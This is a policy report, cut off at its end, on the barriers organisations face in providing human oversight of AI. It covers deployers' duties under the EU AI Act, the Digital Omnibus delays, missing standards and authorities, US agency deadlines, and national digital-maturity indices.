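# Barriers to human oversight of AI in the organisations that use it: digital maturity, money, trained staff and changing rules

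## What human oversight requires of an organisation that uses AI

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system, interpret its output, and can disregard, correct or stop it. Lawmakers call for it where a wrong output could injure someone or deprive them of a job, a loan or a benefit. In the European Union, the duty comes mainly from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act's obligations concern high-risk AI systems, whose use can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law already regulates, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The high-risk duties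 start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Providers and deployers

The Act splits responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer, such as a hospital, bank, employer or council, uses the system under its own authority.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for oversight that draws on psychology, computer science and law, gives the example of an AI tool that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient has a haemorrhage. The company that builds and sells the tool is the provider, and the hospital that runs it is the deployer. The provider decides what appears on the screen and whether the tool can be halted, while the hospital decides who looks at the screen,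 for how long, and with what power to act.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish the hospital staff who use the tool from those who oversee it. The users are radiologists and emergency clinicians, who review the flags, read the images and decide on treatment. The deployer assigns human oversight to a senior radiologist, who audits decisions, and to clinical safety officers, who watch for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. One person can hold both roles, since a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for a patient is also overseeing the system at that moment.

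A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. According to *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), on the legal blog Data Protection Report, this happens when an organisation puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or creates an AI agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs. Data Protection Report also notes that under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a high-risk system stays high-risk however closely people take part in its use, so adding a human reviewer does not change its class. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a reviewer changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which it is used, and that the rules already require human oversight of every high-risk system.

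### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act addresses the provider. It requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* then lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

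- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to notice anomalies, faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it;
- interpret the output correctly, which for the CT tool means knowing what a given haemorrhage probability implies for the patient;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
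- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state through a stop button or a similar procedure.

Automation bias differs from the others because it lies in the overseer, and no control on a screen removes it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes an example from British policing. In 2017 Durham Constabulary introduced a tool that sorted people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. Such deference can seem sensible to a person who believes that the system has made a calculation beyond their own expertise, because that belief gives them a reason to leave the result alone.

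In *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle), Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at Wardyński & Partners, explains how the power to override affects staffing. In his reading, a provider can satisfy this requirement either by making outputs reversible or by letting the overseer keep the system out of a case before it does anything. If nobody can undo an output, only the second option remains, and someone must examine every case beforehand. His example is software that watches several thousand students in an exam and ejects those it judges to be cheating. An ejected student loses the chance to sit the exam, so the overseer must see each ejection before it happens and have time to consider it. Where people can reverse an output, Wojdyło thinks later checks on selected cases may suffice, such as those that someone contests.

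The Act therefore does not require a human decision in every case. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this rule.

### What the deployer must supply

Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the necessary support. The Act does not define these four terms, so each deployer has to work out what they mean from guidance and its own circumstances.

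Competence includes knowledge of the field as well as of the software. The EDPS observes that overseeing a tool that finds disease in MRI scans may require expertise in radiology, and that overseeing one that produces credit scores may require expertise in finance. A recital of the Act also calls for an adequate level of AI literacy, which means staff know enough to use an AI system with an understanding of its limits and risks. The EDPS says training should include real examples of the system's failures and instruction on how to respond to them. Authority means that overseers can reject an output without fearing for their position if the system later turns out to have been right. Support is the least precise of the four terms, but it seems to include time to review, access to records, technical help and the backing of managers.

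The same article sets other duties that affect what overseers have to work with, and an organisation can meet them only if it can find its own records. Where the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities.

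### How much Article 26 demands

Lawyers disagree about whether a deployer must carry out the oversight measures that a provider specifies. Article 14(3) lets the provider build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that nothing compels the deployer to implement the measures identified for it. In their view, the general duty to follow instructions "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms", and the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) requires only passive observation and suspending use when a risk appears. On this reading, the deployer's only explicit oversight duty is to choose competent people.

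Wojdyło sets out much the same case but rejects it. The Act never states that deployers must ensure effective oversight during use. Read literally, Article 26(2) might specify only who carries out oversight if a deployer chooses to have any. The special rule for biometric identification could suggest that human checks are optional elsewhere, and Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities.

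The wording of Article 26(1) is strong evidence against this reading. It requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use the system in accordance with its instructions (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 13(3)(d) requires the provider to include the human oversight measures in those instructions, so a hospital that ignores the measures is not using the tool as instructed. Gardhouse and colleagues do not discuss Article 26(1) at this point in their argument, and instead cite Article 13(1), which concerns the provider's transparency, for the duty to follow instructions.

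Article 26(3) also gives deployers only limited freedom. That freedom is "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which assumes that deployers implement those measures. *In Principle* adds an argument from Article 27, which requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights and describe how they implement oversight. These deployers include public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring systems. The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments on 16 November 2026 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), likewise reads Article 14(3) as giving responsibilities to both the provider and the deployer, though its guide is not binding.

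So the claim that deployers need only name competent people looks wrong. But a weaker form of the complaint still holds, because the duty under Article 26(1) is about as demanding as the provider's instructions. If the provider specifies only that a qualified clinician should review outputs, the hospital must arrange for that, but the Act sets no number of cases, minutes or staff. If the provider does not mention oversight, Article 26(1) gives little support for a duty, and the case for one rests on Article 26(2) and the recitals. In June 2026 the law firm Hogan Lovells noted that Commission guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers were still to come.

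### Approving outputs and changing outcomes

A deployer has no working oversight if the person it puts in the process can approve outputs but cannot change what happens. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when the person's involvement is active and improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than being a formality. It calls oversight "effective" when that involvement has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation, and its definition of "effective" sets a harder test than Article 14, which concerns what overseers are able to do rather than what their involvement changes.

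Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Client advisers had formal authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Such an arrangement would fail the training and support requirements of Article 26(2), and offices that prohibited overrides would also fail its authority requirement.

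Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is harder to judge under the Act's wording. The system compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices and, according to the EDPS, in theory had the power and understanding to override the system. Many approved notices without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. Whether Article 26(2) would cover this failure depends on how broadly an authority interprets "support". Gaube and colleagues warn more generally that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it creates an illusion of control.

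The distinction also matters under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The article gives individuals the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, authorisation by law and explicit consent, but an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. The right applies whether or not the system counts as high-risk, or as AI at all. The word "solely" is important because, in the EDPS's view, a process is equivalent in effect to an automated one when the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The EDPS advises deployers whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat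 the system as if it were operating autonomously.

### Four barriers

Four things commonly stand between a deployer and oversight of the meaningful kind.

Digital maturity is the extent to which an organisation has usable digital records, connected systems, and the staff and routines to run them. It limits what an overseer can check. For example, if a benefits officer's files show one income and the applicant declares another, the officer needs a further record to establish which is correct before judging the system's recommendation.

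Money determines how long an overseer can spend on a case. Large technology companies often pay subcontractors to review content that the companies' software has flagged, and the subcontractors' moderators must assess each item within seconds.

Trained staff can tell a sound output from an unsound one. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret scores from a tool that estimates the risk of severe partner violence, and were unsure how much weight to give them.

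Organisations find it hard to know what to prepare for because both the rules and the technology are changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that late technical standards and late arrangements for national supervision made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The barriers make one another worse. If an overseer needs six minutes for a case instead of three because the relevant history is in another system or on paper, the same caseload takes twice the staff hours. Slower review costs more, and training is easy to cut when the budget is short. Overseers with less training then take longer over difficult cases, or approve them when time is short. When the rules or the software change, the organisation has to repeat some of the training out of the same budget. The Polish advisers had several of these problems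 at once.

The result is fragmented oversight, which varies widely between deployers under the same duty. Suppose two hospitals buy the same CT tool with the same instructions. The first gives a senior radiologist fixed hours each week to audit the tool's flags, displays earlier scans on the same screen, and lets the radiologist suspend the tool. The second adds the audit to the duties of whoever is on call, who has to request earlier scans from another site and ask a manager before switching anything off. Both can name a qualified overseer, and Article 26(3) leaves each free to organise the work in its own way.

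## Finding out which rules apply while the dates and texts change

A deployer's first step is to work out which rules cover each AI system it uses and when they start to apply. In 2026 the dates changed for almost every high-risk system in the European Union. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk duties six days before they were due to start. An organisation that still plans from the Act as published in 2024 is using the wrong dates.

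### Which date applies

Under the 2024 text of the Act, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in products regulated by the laws listed in Annex I. The European Union moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The postponed duties include Article 14, on designing systems for oversight, and Article 26, on assigning people to it.

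Other duties already apply, or have dates of their own:

| Date | What starts | Who should take note |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; AI literacy (amended in July 2026) | Every deployer |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including transparency duties | Deployers that use emotion recognition, biometric categorisation or deepfakes, or publish certain AI-written texts |
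| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-made sexual images of people without their consent, and on child sexual abuse material | Every deployer |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses | Employers, banks, schools, benefits offices |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Hospitals that use AI medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | Public bodies |

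The transparency duties are easy to miss because they apply even to systems that are not high-risk. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the example of a shop whose cameras read customers' expressions to choose advertisements for them. The shop must put up a notice telling customers so. The article also cites the law firm Morgan Lewis, which points out that providers of older systems have four extra months to mark AI-generated content, while deployers have no transition period. Article 22 of the GDPR, on solely automated decisions, continues to apply whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable.

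Secondary sources sometimes give wrong dates. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026 as the date Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus. The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July. A text from the Council of the EU (2026) records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, so the May date must be wrong. This mistake does no harm because no duty runs from the adoption date, but a similar mistake in a start date could do harm. The European Commission's *Article 70* page, like the rest of its AI Act Service Desk, shows the consolidated text as at 27 July 2026 and labels the passages that the Omnibus added or amended.

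### AI inside regulated products

For AI in products, a deployer also needs to know which section of Annex I lists the product law. The Act applies directly to products covered by Section A, such as medical devices. The CT tool that flags possible haemorrhages would normally fall under Section A, so the duties of the hospital using it would start on 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already gives equal protection and can replace certain AI Act requirements. The replaceable requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. They include Article 14, so the oversight measures in the instructions for a hospital's AI tool might in future follow medical device law. The hospital would still have to assign overseers, because that duty is in Article 26.

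The Omnibus moved the EU's machinery regulation to Section B, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The provisions to carry over include the section containing Article 14, but not Article 26. A factory that runs an AI-controlled press may therefore never have a duty under the AI Act to assign competent overseers, and would have to look to machinery law and workplace safety law instead.

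Some systems are probably no longer classed as high-risk. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A deployer that classified its systems before July 2026 should check those classifications again.

### Systems first sold before the new dates

The date a system first reached the market can matter more than the date the deployer bought it. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the start date for its high-risk duties is exempt from those duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A recital explains that the exemption applies by type and model, so if the provider lawfully sold one unit before that date, later units of the same model are also exempt as long as the design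 stays the same. The exemption covers "operators", which in the Act includes deployers.

A private employer that buys a CV-sifting tool in 2029 does not have to assign anyone to oversee it under Article 26 if the provider first sold that model in 2026 and has not significantly changed its design. A competitor that buys a model launched in 2028 for the same work must assign someone. For high-risk systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the design.

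A deployer usually cannot establish these facts by itself, so it needs the provider to state in writing when the model first went on sale in the EU and to give notice of any design change. Relying on the exemption is still risky, because suppliers update software often and the article does not define "significant". An update could end the exemption, and the deployer would then need a trained overseer immediately.

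### The missing standards

The late technical standards that helped cause the postponement are harmonised standards. The European Commission asks one or more of the recognised standards organisations to draft them, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, those who follow the standards have a presumption of compliance.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August 2025, which they also missed. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls "an exceptional and temporary measure". They would skip the final vote on a draft if it did well in its public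 enquiry, when national members and others comment on it, and leave the comments for the next version.

Only one standard, EN 18286, is finished so far. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. A hospital or council that only uses AI would find little in it about its own oversight staff. The European Parliament Research briefing lists all the other standards as still under development in October 2026.

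The standard on human oversight has changed its number, so older guidance can mislead readers. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, lists EN 18229-1 as "Logging, transparency and human oversight". The German institute DIN now lists Part 1 as "Logging" alone, and oversight has moved to a new document, EN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records that the draft of Part 3 came out on 7 August 2026 and that the public enquiry closed on 7 October. DIN sells the draft from €105.20.

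EN 18286 gives a rough idea of when Part 3 might be ready. Its enquiry was about to open in late October 2025, and the Official Journal cited the standard a year later. At the same pace, Part 3 would be ready around August 2027, about four months before the Annex III duties begin. That would leave little time to retrain staff or renegotiate a contract, and nothing in the standards bodies' record so far suggests they will be early.

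Part 3 may also help deployers less than they hope, because DIN describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Similarly, the presumption of compliance applies to AI systems, so a hospital could buy a tool that follows the standard and still have nobody with the time to watch it. The Commission's guidelines will probably be more useful to deployers. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the provisions those guidelines must explain, and required the Commission to pay particular attention to small firms and local public authorities. It set no deadline for the guidance on Article 26.

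The way the standards bodies work is also disputed. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters to deployers because the drafting committees help decide what providers must tell deployers about oversight.

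### The missing authorities

The other cause of the postponement was the member states' delay in naming authorities. Each state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least two. A notifying authority approves the bodies that certify AI systems, and a market surveillance authority takes complaints, investigates and penalises. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 states had announced no authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. Shortly after the deadline, ECO's *Portugal is not alone* reported that seven countries had appointed a regulator.

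By 17 June 2026 nine states had named both kinds of authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. Another twelve had appointed one, announced a choice or drafted a law. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed none. Several countries were close to moving up a group. Germany's bill was waiting for parliament, and Poland's lower house had passed one on 11 June.

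The counts vary with what each source measures. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, a list of national contact points, showed eight countries at one stage in 2026, three of them still awaiting a final decision. It left Denmark and Finland blank, although both had laws in force that named their authorities. Sources also conflict on Denmark. The newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that the country had not yet appointed a national supervisor and lacked a route for complaints. However, the Future of Life Institute cites a Danish law, in force since August 2025, that gives the role to the Agency for Digital Government. The sources may differ because a government can name an authority well before anyone there is ready to take a complaint.

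Article 26 will require deployers to notify the authorities if a system presents a risk, but in June 2026 six countries had no authority for them to notify. Even where authorities exist, finding the right one takes some work. Cyprus gave the whole task to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies.

The Omnibus has divided supervision further by giving the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Most organisations that use those systems remain under national supervision. If a council's chatbot goes wrong, the AI Office may investigate the provider while a national authority investigates the council.

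### A weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied to all AI systems, high-risk or not, since February 2025. The 2024 text required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of literacy among their staff. Since July 2026 they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The new text adds that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

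The European Union gives two reasons in the recitals. Businesses and others it consulted said that strict obligations did not suit every type of organisation, and the obligations also created an extra burden, particularly for smaller firms. The Commission and the member states must now help, and the Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

The Commission had originally proposed replacing the organisations' duty with one on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, argued in a joint opinion of January 2026 that the organisations' duty should stay. The final text is a compromise that keeps this duty, but an inspector would find it harder to show a breach. An employer that offers a short online course has arguably taken a measure to support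 literacy, even if nobody learned from it.

Changing "ensure" to "support" in Article 4 makes less legal difference than it suggests, because the old wording was already a best-efforts duty. How much the change matters depends on the system. For high-risk systems, the Omnibus did not change the training requirement in Article 26(2), but postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, Article 4 is the Act's only general rule on training the people who use AI, and lawmakers relaxed it when they postponed the stricter one. An organisation that cuts its training budget because of the new Article 4 will probably have to restore it a year later.

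### A deadline that did not move

The United States government, by contrast, kept to the deadline it set for its own agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gave them until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. The safeguards include testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring for harm, adequate staff training, fail-safes and a way to appeal. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how agencies responded, based on questions to 28 of them and on the AI inventories that agencies publish.

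Some departments did the compliance work. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It retired four other uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements.

Others were late or incomplete. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, yet its inventory listed the system's monitoring protocols as still in progress and its independent review as unfinished. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact systems. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security uses a face-matching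 app, Mobile Fortify, in law enforcement.

A few systems left the scope of the rules because agencies changed their labels. The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant or a filing tool does not obviously decide anything about a person's rights or safety. But an outsider cannot tell an honest correction from an evasion by reading the inventory. It would help if someone other than the system's owner wrote down the reason for each change at the time.

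The American experience partly supports both sides of the argument about deadlines. A fixed date produced visible activity, including retirements that might not have happened otherwise. But completed fields show only that an agency filled them in, and several large departments missed the date with little apparent consequence. Lack of notice is a poor excuse, because agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, two years before the deadline, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop.

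### Rules in other countries

An organisation that works across borders has to work out which rules apply, and when, in each jurisdiction. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires human management and supervision of high-impact AI, but the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The European Union instead postponed the oversight duty itself.

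Colorado's 2024 AI law lets people appeal against some adverse decisions made with AI, with human review where technically feasible. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature delayed it to 30 June 2026. The timetable has changed at least once, so a company operating in the state should check the current statute before relying on either date.

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are outside the EU but belong to the European Economic Area, which adopts much of EU law. In June 2026 the AI Act did not yet apply in any of them, although Norway expected its own implementing law that summer. A company with offices in Stockholm and Oslo could therefore have different duties in each city for the same recruitment tool.

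### Relief or a longer gap in protection

Without the EU's delay, providers would have had to prove compliance in August 2026 with no cited standard to follow, and in many countries no authority could have told a deployer whether its arrangements were adequate. The European Union argues that this would have raised costs sharply and risked the rules being applied differently from one country to the next. The delay also makes sense for deployers, since the instructions they must follow need not describe oversight measures until the high-risk duties start.

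However, the delay means that people whose job applications or benefit claims pass through high-risk systems must wait at least 16 more months for protection. Under the Article 111 exemption, any model that reaches the market between August 2026 and December 2027 now also counts as an older system. Unless it is meant for public authorities, it can stay outside the high-risk duties for as long as its design does not change significantly, so for these systems the delay may be permanent. The recitals explain the exemption as time for providers to adapt, but that argument gets weaker with each year that an unchanged model remains on sale.

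The benefit of the extra time depends on what the authorities do with it. In October, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. In November, Uuk reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. The new dates do not depend on the standards being ready, so if the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless lawmakers amend the Act a second time.

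On balance, the delay was defensible for providers, who lacked the technical standards. It is harder to defend for the basic duty to put a competent person in charge, because organisations can appoint someone and give them time without a technical standard. Lawmakers could have started a simple version of that duty in 2026 and left the rest for later.

### Preparing now or waiting

Organisations have some reason to wait before writing detailed procedures, because they may have to pay to redo any that they base on today's drafts. The Commission has not yet explained Article 26, the oversight standard is still a draft, and the standards bodies' shortcut means a second edition could come soon after the first.

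Much of the work does not depend on the final wording of the rules. Under any likely version, a deployer needs to know which systems it uses, who oversees each one, whether that person can stop it, and where the logs are. Much of this work also helps with GDPR duties that already apply. It is slow, and several US departments failed to finish it even with a year's formal notice. It makes sense to start these tasks now and delay spending on anything tied to a particular clause or standard, such as certification, specialised compliance software or long written procedures.

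Contracts need attention first, because a three-year agreement signed today will still be in force when the Annex III duties begin. The agreement should require the provider to supply oversight instructions, give access to logs, report design changes and state when the model first went on sale.

An organisation that has waited too long usually cannot produce a list of its systems with a start date for each. Its plan may still show 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2027 for everything, including medical devices and exempt systems. Managers may say the whole Act has been postponed, although the transparency duties and the prohibitions already apply. Another warning sign is that the organisation moves several systems out of the high-risk category shortly before a deadline without recording why.

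Premature preparation also has recognisable signs. A supplier may advertise a product as compliant with the EU's harmonised standard on human oversight, although the only standard cited by October 2026 concerns quality management. Internal procedures may refer to EN 18229-1 for oversight, which means someone wrote them from the old draft. Or the organisation may have bought certificates and templates but still not set aside hours for its overseers to do the job.

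Either way, one named person should keep the list up to date by checking the Official Journal at fixed intervals. Each entry should record the legal basis, the start date, the competent authority and the date of the last check. The next dates to watch are 1 August 2027, when the Commission's guidelines on AI in regulated products are due, and 2 August 2027, its deadline for specifying where product law replaces the Act's own requirements.

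## Judging what a country's digital capacity can support

A deployer that knows its duties and when they apply still has to judge how much support its country can provide. Overseers in a hospital or benefits office depend on records, registers and guidance that mostly come from outside the organisation, and no single employer can build a population register or set up a regulator. A deployer can consult published national scores for digital maturity or AI readiness, but these mostly measure the conditions around oversight rather than oversight itself, so it needs to know what goes into each score before relying on it.

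### What overseers need from their country

An overseer who doubts an AI output needs an independent record to check it against, and linked registers make that check quick enough to do routinely. Estonia links electronic health records, insurance data and population databases in one platform that supports AI tools, according to the WHO/Europe release *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025). Hospitals in countries without such a platform may have to build the links themselves or manage without them.

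Connected registers also spread mistakes. If a wrong income figure passes from one register to three others, an officer who compares all four will find that they agree. The deployer therefore needs to know where each record came from, as well as how quickly staff can open it.

A working regulator can answer questions before an organisation buys an AI system and take reports afterwards, but six EU countries still had no AI Act authority in June 2026. Guidance is most useful in the language overseers work in. Spanish councils can read a guide to human oversight from Spain's AI agency, but Bulgaria had no national AI authority to write one for its councils.

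Some countries also offer public training. Estonia set up its Digital State Academy in 2021 for government employees and is now opening it to everyone. The European Commission's *Digital Decade 2026 country report* (2026) on Estonia lists more than 45,000 registered users and over ten courses on data and AI. The free courses for healthcare staff cover subjects such as e-health basics, information security and data protection, so a hospital would still have to teach its radiologists how their particular AI tool fails.

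A regulatory sandbox is a test environment that a regulator supervises, usually for a limited time and before a product goes on sale. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one for AI, alone or with other states. Sandboxes mainly serve providers, but a hospital can take part as a partner and watch how its own staff respond to the tool being tested. A provider can use the regulator's report from the sandbox as evidence of compliance, but the report does not show that a different hospital has the staff to oversee the tool.

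### The EU's Digital Decade data

The European Union tracks its members' digital development through the Digital Economy and Society Indicators (DESI), a dashboard of around 50 national figures on skills, networks, businesses and public services (European Commission, *DESI 2026 methodological note*, 2026).

The methods differ between figures. To assess public services, mystery shoppers visited over 14,000 government websites in November 2025 and evaluated 96 services that people need when they move house, study or start a business, according to Capgemini's *eGovernment Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). The European Commission's *Digital Decade 2025 eHealth indicator study* uses survey answers to score how well citizens can access their own health records online.

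Estonia is near the top on public services and Romania is well below average. The Netherlands is included because of the benefits affair discussed below.

| DESI 2026 | Estonia | Netherlands | Romania | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital public services for citizens (out of 100) | 97.2 | 90.7 | 64.2 | 84.6 |
| Online access to health records (out of 100) | 100 | 69.3 | 75.1 | 86.5 |
| People with at least basic digital skills | 62.5% | 83.6% | 31.8% | 60.4% |
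| ICT specialists as a share of employment | 6.8% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Businesses using AI | 23.4% | 33.2% | 5.2% | 20.0% |

Romania's figures are low, and the European Commission's *Digital Decade Short Country Report 2026* (2026) on the country recommends making the national data-exchange platform operational so that state applications can share data. Until that happens, an overseer who wants a second record may have to request it from another office.

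The European Commission's *Digital Decade Short Country Report 2026* (2026) on the Netherlands calls the country a leader in digitalisation, but adds that nobody has a full national overview of which hospitals share health data. Romania scores higher than the Netherlands on access to health records. A Dutch hospital that relied on the country's reputation for digitalisation could overestimate what the people overseeing its AI can look up.

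The public services score also needs careful reading because it combines services for residents with services for users from other EU countries. Estonia leads the EU average by about 13 points on the combined score, but by under 4 points (97.6 against 94.0) on services for residents alone. The figure for residents is more relevant to a council officer who handles mostly local claims.

None of the figures in the country reports measures human oversight. Mystery shoppers see a government website, but they can't see whether anyone in the office behind it checks automated decisions. The Commission did exercise some oversight of its own use of AI. It used models from the French company Mistral to draft part of the country analysis and had its officers verify the drafts.

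### The OECD's index of digital government

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, scores central governments on digital government from 0 to 1. Its *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026) averages six equally weighted dimensions, such as how well governments share data and how far they design services around users. Senior officials in 36 member countries and six candidate countries answered 94 questions and supplied evidence, which OECD staff checked. Korea scored highest, at 0.95, and Costa Rica scored lowest among members, at 0.45. Romania, a candidate, scored 0.24, which a separate OECD country note describes as far below the average of 0.70.

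The index measures policies and foundations. According to the OECD, the index does not measure how digitised particular services are or how many people use them. The 2025 results cover only 2023 and 2024, and do not include Germany or the United States.

This index comes closest to measuring oversight of the numerical indices here. Governments earn points for bodies that oversee AI in the public sector or give ethical advice on it, for risk assessments of digital projects, and for rules on the transparency and ethical use of algorithms. But a government can have an ethics board even if its benefits officers approve every AI output they see. By 2025, every OECD country in the survey also had some instrument for the ethical use of algorithms, so that item no longer distinguishes between them.

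In the detailed scores, governments did worse on monitoring than on strategy, policy tools or implementation in five of the six dimensions. More public bodies now keep inventories of the data they hold, but fewer governments assess whether those inventories are accurate and complete. Overseers may therefore find a register on the official list and still not know whether they can trust its contents.

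For this purpose, the index's data dimension is worth reading before the total. Lithuania has a lower total than the Netherlands (0.61 against 0.65) but a higher score for governing and sharing data (0.88 against 0.67). Small differences in the totals also mean little. When OECD staff tried 10,000 different sets of weights, they could confidently place fifteen countries above the average and twenty-one below it, which is much coarser than a ranking.

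The same paper has a separate index of open data, meaning data that governments publish for anyone to reuse. Romania scores 0.59 on this index and the Netherlands 0.49, although the Netherlands scores higher on digital government. Published datasets seldom help an overseer with an individual case, because a government cannot publish a claimant's payslips or a patient's scans.

### Rankings and assessments of AI readiness

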